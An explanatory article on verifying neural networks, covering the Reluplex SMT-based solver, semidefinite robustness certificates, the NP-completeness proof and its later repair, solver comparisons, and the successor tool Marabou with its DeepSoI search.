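# Reluplex and semidefinite certificates: two Stanford approaches to verifying neural networks

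## The question both Stanford groups asked

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a stated region. Testing cannot prove this because each test covers one input and a region usually contains infinitely many, so a network can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Before 2017, verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

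Two groups at Stanford University then took up the problem on larger networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an algorithm that decides such questions exactly. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) computed a guaranteed limit on how badly an attacker could make a network perform, and trained the network to lower that limit. Later that year they published a tighter limit for networks trained by other methods, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). The field now holds an annual competition between verifiers. Its organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, still call verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

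### Networks and adversarial examples

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a few sensor readings from an aircraft. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If v₀ is the input, the values at hidden layer i are

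vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification takes them as given.

A neuron is active when its weighted sum (bias included) is positive, and the ReLU then outputs the sum unchanged. It is inactive when the sum is negative, and the ReLU then outputs 0. If we knew which neurons were active, the whole network would reduce to a single linear function and most questions about it would be easy. But inputs in the same region can produce many different patterns of active and inactive neurons. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties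 of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violating input is quick to check by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Such questions became pressing for image classifiers when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a perturbation that a person can hardly perceive. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could also mislead a different network trained on different images. An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a natural input but that the classifier labels wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture that still looks like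 a panda, but that the network labels as some other animal.

A proof needs a precise definition of "close," and human perception is hard to write down, so researchers use a distance. An ℓ∞ limit of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε, while an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets an attacker shift every pixel at once, each up or down by as much as a tenth of the full range. Raghunathan and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ limit and acknowledged that it was a proxy. They defended the choice by saying that nobody yet knew how to build an accurate image classifier that could withstand even this simplified attacker.

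### One question in two forms

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Barrett and Kochenderfer of the Reluplex group co-wrote, states the problem in its general form. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the property holds if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

Verifiers usually look for a violation by asking whether any input in X produces an output outside Y. If the answer is SAT (satisfiable), the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample. If the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no such input exists and the property holds. These names can confuse newcomers, because "satisfiable" means that the property fails, but they have stuck. The 2026 competition also uses this convention. Its specifications describe a counterexample, and a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits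 the description. Queries of this form can express many kinds of properties. Katz and colleagues could ask, for instance, whether a collision-avoidance network would ever advise "clear of conflict" with another aircraft close by and on a collision course. Robustness to adversarial examples is the special case in which X contains everything within ε of a given image and Y contains the outputs that rank the correct class first.

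Raghunathan and colleagues posed the robustness problem as an optimisation. Take an image x̄ whose correct class is c, and some wrong class k. The margin of k over c is the score of k minus the score of c, and the quantity of interest is the largest margin an attacker can reach:

m*(k) = max [f(x)ₖ − f(x)𝒸] over all x within ε of x̄.

If m*(k) is negative for every wrong class k, no allowed perturbation changes the classification. Handwritten digits have ten classes, so each image requires nine maximisations.

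The two forms of the question are equivalent. If the exact value of m*(k) is negative, no input in the region brings class k level with the correct class, so the query "can k draw level or win?" is UNSAT. If it is zero or more, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample and the query is SAT. Conversely, a program that only answers queries can find the maximum to any desired precision by binary search. Each query tests whether the margin can reach some threshold, and the answer halves the remaining range. Katz and colleagues searched over the size of the region in the same way, and for one input they placed the largest safe perturbation between 0.025 and 0.05.

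The equivalence also holds for properties that aren't about classification. Suppose the acceptable outputs are those satisfying a list of linear constraints, Cy ≤ d. Liu and colleagues point out that one can append layers to the network that compute the largest entry of Cf(x) − d, the amount by which the output breaks the worst-violated constraint. The property holds exactly when the maximum of this value over X is at most zero, so checking an aircraft property can also be posed as a maximisation.

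The semidefinite approach relies on the fact that a provable upper bound U(k) on m*(k) can be enough to answer the robustness query. If U(k) is negative, m*(k) must be negative too. A set of these bounds, one for each wrong class and all below zero, is a certificate for the image. If some U(k) is positive, it doesn't settle whether the network is robust, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too high.

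### Bounds from above and from below

A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the maximisation with an easier one that allows everything the real network can do, along with some behaviour that it cannot. Its maximum is therefore never below the true one. For example, let the input x range from −1 to 1, let two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum. The output equals |x|, so its true maximum is 1. A crude relaxation requires each neuron to lie between 0 and 1, but doesn't require both to depend on the same x. It therefore allows both neurons to equal 1, which is impossible in the real network, and gives an upper bound of 2. This bound proves that the output stays below 3, but it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, although that is also true.

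A better relaxation keeps x as a variable and bounds each ReLU with straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two limits add up to 1, so the bound is exact here. In larger networks, a gap generally remains between the bound and the true maximum.

Maximising over such straight-line enclosures is a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Standard methods solve linear programs efficiently, and the best known is the simplex algorithm. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programs, a more expressive family of convex problems in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

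An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") instead decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may combine "and", "or" and "not" with statements of arithmetic such as 2x + y ≤ 3. One part of the program works through the logical cases, and another checks whether the arithmetic in each case is consistent. A ReLU with input x and output y is easy to write as such a formula: "either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0".

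Attacks give a lower bound on the maximum margin, since the true maximum is at least as large as any margin an attack reaches. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. A successful attack shows that the query is SAT. If the attack fails, the query remains undecided because a better attack might succeed. The relaxation has the opposite weakness.

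Liu and colleagues sort verifiers by two properties. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. A sound and complete method that always finishes will always give the right answer. Every method in their survey is sound if rounding errors are ignored. Reluplex is also complete. The certificate of January 2018 is not, because its relaxation can be too loose to prove a true property. Unsoundness is a much more serious failing than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may withhold approval from a safe network. Neither group was willing to give up soundness, but they disagreed about how much to sacrifice for completeness.

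### Who the groups were and what moved them

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer released Reluplex in February 2017. Barrett came from formal verification, which proves programs and chips correct. His 2003 Stanford dissertation helped found SMT solving, and he had worked on hardware verification for Intel before rejoining Stanford as a professor in September 2016. Julian and Kochenderfer had worked on using neural networks to replace the large lookup table in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

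That replacement created a certification problem. Earlier certification work had included running the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that such tests cannot show that a network is free of faults between the tested points. In the summer-school lecture *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) listed code reviews, refactoring and invariants (conditions that a program must always maintain) among the familiar software engineering techniques that do not work on a network. In the talk *Towards Formally Verified Deep Neural Networks*, Barrett (2018) warned that being unable to reason automatically about such opaque systems was "likely to severely hinder" their use in the real world. Intel and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was developing ACAS Xu, supported the work.

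Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, of Stanford's computer science department, started from the poor record of defences against adversarial examples. Researchers would propose a way of hardening image classifiers and show that it withstood the attacks known at the time, but someone would soon publish an attack that defeated it. Raghunathan and colleagues cite one defence that lasted five days.

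More evidence came within weeks of their first paper. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partially. They left out the paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, accepted at the same conference, because its security claim was provable. They also noted that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

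The groups' motives overlapped somewhat. Katz also described the cycle of defences and new attacks in his lecture, and the Reluplex paper includes robustness tests. But a group that must certify a particular controller will want a different tool from a group that wants classifiers nobody can fool.

Katz, Barrett and their co-authors set out to decide the question for the network as it is, and stressed that their procedure treats it as a whole, "without making any simplifying assumptions". They accepted that the worst-case running time would be bad, and relied on long experience with SMT solving that practical cases are often much easier. Barrett described the strategy as dealing with the nonlinear parts of the problem as late as possible and only when necessary.

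Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang considered exact verification too slow. They granted that an SMT solver is correct whenever it finishes, but it could take hours or longer on a single example, even for a network of a few hundred hidden neurons, and using one in training would require a new search at every step. Training against an attack was fast, but they considered it unsafe because it minimises a lower bound on the worst case, so the optimiser may favour networks that merely happen to resist that attack. An upper bound can overstate the worst case but never understate it, and theirs was quick enough to compute that it could be minimised during training. They expected verification of arbitrary networks to remain hard, so they proposed learning networks that are easy to verify, much as programmers can write programs with a proof in mind. Their November 2018 paper dropped the training requirement.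 Its new relaxation gave useful certificates for what they called "foreign networks", which had been trained without regard to the relaxation.

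## Reluplex: deciding a query exactly

The simplex algorithm can answer any query that consists only of linear equations and inequalities. In a query about a ReLU network, the weighted sums are linear equations, and the allowed inputs and unwanted outputs are usually described by linear inequalities. Only the ReLUs do not fit this form, so Katz and colleagues extended simplex to handle them directly. They called the result Reluplex, for "ReLU with Simplex".

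### The simplex method

Textbooks usually present simplex as a way to maximise a linear expression. It first finds a point that satisfies all the constraints, then moves to the best one. Reluplex uses only the first step, because deciding a query only requires determining whether such a point exists.

The algorithm stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable, along with a list of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one "basic" variable as a weighted sum of "non-basic" variables. The algorithm can choose the non-basic values freely, and these determine the basic values. An inequality such as x + z ≥ 1.5 becomes the equation s = x + z, where s is a new basic variable with a lower bound of 1.5. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations but may violate some bounds. The algorithm then corrects the violations one by one while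 keeping the equations true.

An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones. A basic variable cannot change on its own, so if one is out of bounds, the algorithm first performs a pivot. It picks a non-basic variable from the same equation, which must have slack, meaning room within its own bounds to move in the direction that brings the basic variable toward its bound. It then solves the equation for the chosen variable and substitutes the result into the other equations. The chosen variable becomes basic and the out-of-bounds variable becomes non-basic, so an update can move the out-of-bounds variable back to its bound.

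Suppose x and z must each lie between 0 and 1, and we ask whether their sum, s = x + z, can reach 1.5. At the start s is 0, which is too low. Pivoting s with x gives x = s − z, and updating s to 1.5 raises x to 1.5, which is too high. Pivoting x with z gives z = s − x, and updating x to 1 brings z to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, so the answer is SAT.

If we ask for 2.5 instead, the same steps end with s = 2.5, x = 1 and z = 1.5, which is above z's upper bound of 1. To lower z, the algorithm would have to lower s or raise x, but s is already at its lower bound and x at its upper bound, so the answer is UNSAT. The last equation, z = s − x, gives a short proof, since it forces z to be at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

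A poor choice of pivots can make simplex run forever, but there are selection rules, such as Bland's rule, that guarantee it finishes.

### The cost of treating each ReLU as an either-or

An ordinary SMT solver can encode each ReLU as the either-or formula from the previous section, since each half is linear. The logical part of the solver picks one half for every neuron, and simplex checks the resulting linear problem. If that problem has no solution, the logical part tries another combination.

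That can mean 2ⁿ linear problems for n neurons, and each aircraft network that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 hidden neurons. A good solver can rule out many combinations at once, but it may still have to call simplex for every case, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Katz and colleagues reported that this worst case occurs in practice, so the encoding works only for very small networks.

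Much of the solver's work is unnecessary because it fixes a state for each neuron before determining whether that neuron matters to the query. Some neurons cannot change state anywhere in the input region, and others can change without affecting the answer.

### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a time

Simplex allows variables to violate their bounds during the search, and Reluplex also allows them to violate ReLU constraints. Reluplex represents each hidden neuron v by two variables. The backward-facing variable vᵇ is the weighted sum that the neuron receives from the preceding layer, and the forward-facing variable vᶠ is the value that it passes to the next. The tableau holds the equations for the weighted sums, but no equation links vᵇ to vᶠ. Reluplex lists these pairs separately, and each pair may violate vᶠ = max(0, vᵇ) during the search but must satisfy it by the end.

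Reluplex keeps the simplex operations and adds four rules for the pairs:

- **Update_f** repairs a pair by setting vᶠ to max(0, vᵇ). It applies when vᶠ is non-basic.
- **Update_b** repairs a pair from the other side, by setting vᵇ to the current value of vᶠ. It applies when vᵇ is non-basic and vᶠ is not negative.
- **PivotForRelu** makes a basic variable of a pair non-basic, so that one of the updates can follow.
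- **ReluSplit** creates two subproblems, one in which vᵇ is at least 0 (active) and one in which it is at most 0 (inactive).

The success rule also changes. Reluplex may report SAT only when every variable is within its bounds and every pair satisfies the ReLU.

The implementation by Katz and colleagues brings all variables within their bounds before it repairs a broken pair. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, and fixing those may break the pair again. To prevent an endless loop, the program counts the repairs and pivots for each pair and splits on the pair when the count reaches five, a threshold chosen by experiment. Most pairs should settle after a few repairs, so that only the others need splits.

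A small SMT core manages the splits using splitting-on-demand, a method Barrett and others published in 2006. In an ordinary SMT solver, the logical part selects which cases to try. Splitting-on-demand lets the arithmetic part pass a case split to the logical part when one is needed, so the solver doesn't have to list all the cases in advance.

### A query solved without a split

The worked example in Katz and colleagues' paper uses a network with one input x, two hidden neurons p and q, and one output y. The input weights are 1 and −1, both output weights are 1, and there are no biases. This is the small network from the previous section, whose output is |x|. They describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative. The query allows no negative inputs, so the example is unaffected.

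The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is plainly yes, and the interest lies in how Reluplex finds it. Three extra variables encode the network:

s₁ = pᵇ − x
s₂ = qᵇ + x
s₃ = y − pᶠ − qᶠ

The variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ have lower and upper bounds of 0, which forces pᵇ = x, qᵇ = −x and y = pᶠ + qᶠ. The forward variables pᶠ and qᶠ cannot be negative, and the backward variables pᵇ and qᵇ have no bounds. At the start, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are basic and every variable is 0.

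| After this step | x | pᵇ | pᶠ | qᵇ | qᶠ | y | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot s₃ with pᶠ, update s₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Update_b on p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot s₁ with x, update s₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
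| 5. Pivot s₂ with qᵇ, update s₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only y is out of bounds at the start, since it must be at least 0.5. It is non-basic, so step 1 raises it to 0.5. This also raises s₃ to 0.5, although s₃ must be 0. In step 2, the algorithm solves the third equation for pᶠ, giving pᶠ = y − qᶠ − s₃. It then returns s₃ to 0, which raises pᶠ to 0.5.

All the bounds now hold, but neuron p is wrong because its input pᵇ is 0 and its output pᶠ is 0.5. Step 3 applies Update_b to raise pᵇ to 0.5. This fixes the neuron but raises s₁ to 0.5, which violates its bound. Step 4 solves the first equation for x, giving x = pᵇ − s₁, and substitutes this into the second equation, which becomes s₂ = pᵇ + qᵇ − s₁. Returning s₁ to 0 then raises both x and s₂ to 0.5. Step 5 solves the second equation for qᵇ, giving qᵇ = s₁ + s₂ − pᵇ, and returns s₂ to 0, which lowers qᵇ to −0.5.

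Neuron q now has input −0.5 and output 0, as a ReLU should. Every bound and every pair is satisfied, so Reluplex reports SAT with the input x = 0.5. It didn't have to choose whether either neuron was active or inactive, because using the equations to reach an output of at least 0.5 led to an input that determined both states.

### Settling neurons without splitting

An UNSAT answer is harder to reach because Reluplex has to rule out every possible input. It rules out many of them by tightening the bounds on variables. Suppose the tableau contains v = c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ. Then v is at least the value of this sum with each variable that has a positive coefficient set to its lower bound and each variable that has a negative coefficient set to its upper bound. If that value is higher than v's current lower bound, it becomes the new lower bound. Reluplex tightens upper bounds in the same way. These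 bounds don't depend on the variables' current values, and each new bound may lead to others.

If the lower bound of a neuron's backward variable becomes positive, the neuron is active for the rest of the search, and if the upper bound becomes negative, it is inactive. In both cases the ReLU becomes a linear equation, so the search no longer needs to split on it. Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but Katz and colleagues found that eliminating ReLUs made the extra time worthwhile. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after each pivot and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

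The small network shows how splitting on one neuron can determine the state of another. Here x ranges from −1 to 1, and the query is whether the output can reach 1.5. Separate bounds on the two hidden neurons allow a total of 2, as before, so they don't rule out 1.5, but splitting on p does. If p is active, x is at least 0, so the input −x of neuron q is at most 0 and q outputs 0. The total is then at most 1. If p is inactive, it outputs 0 and only q contributes, so the total is again at most 1. Neither branch can reach 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT without a split on q.

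On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs eliminated the rest. For 300 neurons, that is around 30 splits. Thirty nested splits could still produce about a billion branches (2³⁰). That is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but the reduction would not be enough by itself, so the program also has to abandon hopeless branches early.

Reluplex abandons a branch as soon as some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, since no value can satisfy both. Often it can undo more than the latest split. Katz and colleagues describe a search that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that the fifth split had already caused. The program then undoes splits six, seven and eight without exploring their other branches. SAT and SMT solvers had long used this technique, usually called backjumping.

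The paper also describes an optional shortcut for neurons where the lower bound of vᵇ is only slightly below 0. The program can raise that bound to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any solution it then finds also satisfies the original query. But the change excludes some values that the original query allows, so an UNSAT answer to the narrowed problem doesn't prove that the original query is UNSAT.

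Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex can be read as a form of branch and bound. This optimisation method repeatedly divides a problem and uses a relaxation to discard parts it can prove safe. While Reluplex leaves a neuron unsplit, its linear constraints require only that the output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the input's upper bound u. These constraints are a relaxation of the real subproblem, so if they have no solution, neither does the subproblem.

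It is a loose relaxation, however. Bunel and colleagues compared it with the one in Planet, another SMT-based verifier, which Rüdiger Ehlers had also published in 2017. Planet replaces the flat limit u with a sloping line that rises from 0 at the lowest possible input to u at the highest. In the small network, these lines gave the exact bound of 1 in the previous section, so they rule out an output of 1.5 without a split, whereas Reluplex needs one. The quality of the relaxation therefore matters for an exact verifier too, because a loose one increases the number of cases, even though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

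### Why the answers are correct

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex rules are sound and complete. The proof is for exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

A SAT answer is correct because the final values satisfy every condition in the original query. Pivots rewrite the equations in an equivalent form, and updates keep them true. The search can tighten bounds but never loosen them, so values within the final bounds are also within the original ones. The success rule applies only when every ReLU constraint holds.

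If a query has a solution, some branch of the search always contains it, so Reluplex cannot wrongly answer UNSAT. Bound tightening cannot exclude the solution, because it derives only bounds that every solution in the branch must satisfy. Splitting cannot exclude it either, because the solution's value for vᵇ is either at least 0 or at most 0, and one of the two branches allows it.

The failure rule cannot close that branch. It applies only when a basic variable is out of bounds, for example too low, and every non-basic variable in its equation is already at the limit that would raise it most. But in the solution, the same basic variable is high enough and the others are within the same bounds, so at least one of them can still move in the direction that raises it. This contradicts the rule's condition, so Reluplex can report UNSAT only when no solution exists.

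To prove completeness, Katz and colleagues needed just one way of applying the rules that always finishes with an answer. They chose the crudest one, which splits on every neuron first and then runs simplex with Bland's rule on each of the remaining linear problems. The 2017 version of this argument has a small gap. Its split rule changes only the bounds on vᵇ, but the proof assumes that each branch also fixes the relation between the two variables, with vᶠ = vᵇ when the neuron is active and vᶠ = 0 when it is inactive. Adding these equations to the branches closes the gap.

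With this practical strategy, Reluplex is guaranteed to stop eventually, because each pair can be repaired only a limited number of times before a split, each neuron needs at most one split on any branch, and simplex terminates between repairs. But the number of branches can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Why no exact method is likely to be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues argued that this exponential growth is inherent in the problem, by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to find values that make every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

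The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network and a query. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − c. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three entries are 0, the clause equals 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause equals 1, however many entries are 1. The network outputs the sum of the clauses, and the query is whether this sum can equal the number of clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, the answer is SAT exactly when the original problem has a solution.

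That condition was hard to enforce because network inputs are real numbers, and linear bounds that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every value between them. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude those values by adding a piece of network for each input that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. The query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would meet this requirement.

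Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that every input between 0 and 1 passes. In the middle of the range both terms are 0, which the query allows. If we set every input to 0.5, each negated variable is also 0.5, so the entries of every clause add up to 1.5 and every clause equals 1. The query would therefore be satisfiable for any 3-SAT problem, including those with no solution.

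Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty expression with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

and required it to equal 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance from x to ½, so the expression is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. With this change the reduction works.

They also found a gap in the other half of the proof. NP-completeness also requires that solutions be quick to check, and Katz and colleagues had relied on checking a proposed input by running the network on it. But the input consists of real numbers, and the proof gave no limit on how many digits they might need, so the check could take exponentially long.

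Sälzer and Lange avoided the difficulty by using the state of each neuron, active or inactive, as evidence instead of an input. This takes one bit per neuron. Once the states are fixed, the query becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The extended version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also established the missing limit on the length of the input. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is reasonably short to write down, so a satisfiable query always has a reasonably short input that satisfies it.

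The original claim was therefore true, and Sälzer and Lange had said they saw no reason to doubt it. They noted that Katz and colleagues had published their own repair of the 3-SAT construction in a 2021 extended version of the Reluplex paper, but had not fixed the gap about the size of the input.

The repaired result also holds for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, where a 3-SAT problem with n variables and m clauses can be encoded with only 2n + m ReLUs. The 2022 paper proves the same hardness for networks that use ReLUs alone, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). Making a network shallow or restricting its weights to a few values therefore does not make exact verification easy in general.

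Sälzer and Lange showed that if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed number, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are, because one can try every combination of ReLU states. This supports Katz and colleagues' decision to concentrate on avoiding splits. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, so they had to run experiments to learn how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

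### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) and with Gurobi, an optimiser for linear programs, including those in which some variables must be whole numbers (mixed-integer problems). They ran eight simple queries on two of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. For each query, every solver had four hours to determine whether a particular output could reach a given constant. The correct answer was SAT for all eight.

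| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1, 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a total of 137 seconds. Gurobi was faster on the three queries it solved but ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it needed them.

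This is good evidence that Reluplex could answer queries on which standard tools, used in a straightforward way, got stuck. It is weaker evidence about why, because the experiment did not separate the two causes that Katz and colleagues proposed. They attributed the SMT solvers' results partly to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and partly to exact arithmetic, which they estimated is usually at least ten times slower than the floating-point arithmetic in their own program.

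The choice of queries may also have helped Reluplex, because every query in this comparison was satisfiable. A satisfiable query needs only one suitable input, and Reluplex's repairs are well suited to finding one, as the worked example shows. An attack that cannot prove properties might have found these inputs too. To prove that a property holds, a verifier has to rule out every case. Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to prove properties of the aircraft networks, but they did not report how the other solvers performed on those.

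The encodings leave the most room for doubt. The SMT solvers received each ReLU as an if-then-else statement, a form of the either-or encoding that Katz and colleagues already expected to work badly. For Gurobi they used two switches per neuron, b_on and b_off, each equal to 0 or 1 and together equal to 1. The constraints include

y ≤ M·b_on and y ≤ x + M·b_off,

where M is "a very large positive constant". When b_off is 1, the neuron is inactive and y must be 0. When b_on is 1, the neuron is active and y must equal x. The large M switches off whichever constraint should not apply.

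These constraints describe the ReLU correctly as long as both switches are whole numbers. But a mixed-integer solver gets its bounds by first allowing fractions, and with a large M the constraints then barely restrict the output. Take a neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 1, and let M be 1,000. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but with both switches at one half the constraints allow y to be as large as 500. Bounds this loose are of little use until the solver starts to split.

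A tighter encoding replaces M with limits calculated for each neuron. Bunel and colleagues give a version by Tjeng and Tedrake, which uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's input:

y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ),

where δ is a single switch. In the same example, with l = −1 and u = 1, these constraints allow y to be at most 0.5 at x = 0. Allowing fractions here gives the same sloping line as in Planet's relaxation. The bounds themselves are cheap, since one can get them by carrying the input limits forward through the network one layer at a time.

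Bunel and colleagues observed that a mixed-integer solver's performance depends partly on how the problem is encoded, and repeated the point in a longer version of their work, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019). Reluplex tightened its bounds throughout the search, while the formulation for Gurobi contained only the one large constant. Some of the performance gap may therefore come from Reluplex's better bounds rather than its new rules for repairing ReLUs. Later verifiers built on mixed-integer programming used the tighter encoding.

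## Marabou: the exact solver that replaced Reluplex

In 2019 Katz, Barrett and others replaced the Reluplex program with Marabou, which they wrote from scratch. The first version used a search much like Reluplex's, and most of what was new was outside that search.

Reluplex relied on an outside program for its simplex steps, and passing the equations back and forth took time. Marabou had its own simplex engine. It also accepted other functions made of straight pieces, starting with the maximum of several values, which many image networks use. The completeness argument still holds for these functions because each has a finite number of pieces to split on. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) added the sign function, whose output is either 1 or −1.

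Marabou also used the network's layout, whereas Reluplex had tightened bounds one equation at a time, without regard to which neurons shared an input. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Bounding the two neurons separately allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. If we write both neurons as expressions in x, the difference is x − x = 0. Marabou kept such expressions for every hidden neuron. It did not yet do enough of this to match ReluVal, a verifier built around the same kind of reasoning, which was generally faster in early four-core tests on the aircraft networks.

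### Dividing a query among processors

The other addition was a parallel mode, called split-and-conquer in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020). Marabou first tries to solve a query within a short time limit. If time runs out, it splits the query into smaller ones, gives each a longer limit, and runs them on whichever processors are free. The original query is SAT if any of the smaller queries is SAT, and UNSAT if all of them are UNSAT.

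Marabou can split a problem by dividing the range of a network input or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive. Dividing input ranges works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of one pixel does little for an image with hundreds of them, so the current version splits on inputs by default only when there are ten or fewer. To choose which neuron to split on, Wu and colleagues used a measure called polarity, (u + l)/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. A neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1 has polarity 0, and splitting on it should give two subproblems of similar difficulty. If the range is −1.5 to 0.5, the polarity is −0.5 and the inactive subproblem is likely to be harder.

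### DeepSoI: a cost for broken ReLUs

By version 2.0, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), Marabou no longer used the Reluplex search by default. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) introduced its replacement, DeepSoI, in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. They traced the weakness of Reluplex to its repairs, which can break the linear constraints and so repeat in a cycle until the solver splits the problem into cases.

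DeepSoI never leaves the linear constraints. It works inside the relaxation from the Planet verifier, which encloses each ReLU between the lines vᶠ ≥ 0, vᶠ ≥ vᵇ and a sloping upper line. A solution of this relaxation may still contain neurons with the wrong output, and DeepSoI measures how wrong each one is:

error(v) = min(vᶠ − vᵇ, vᶠ).

The first term is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Neither can be negative inside the relaxation, and the smaller one is 0 exactly when vᶠ = max(0, vᵇ). The cost function is the sum of the smaller errors over all neurons. If it reaches 0, every ReLU constraint holds and the solution is a real counterexample.

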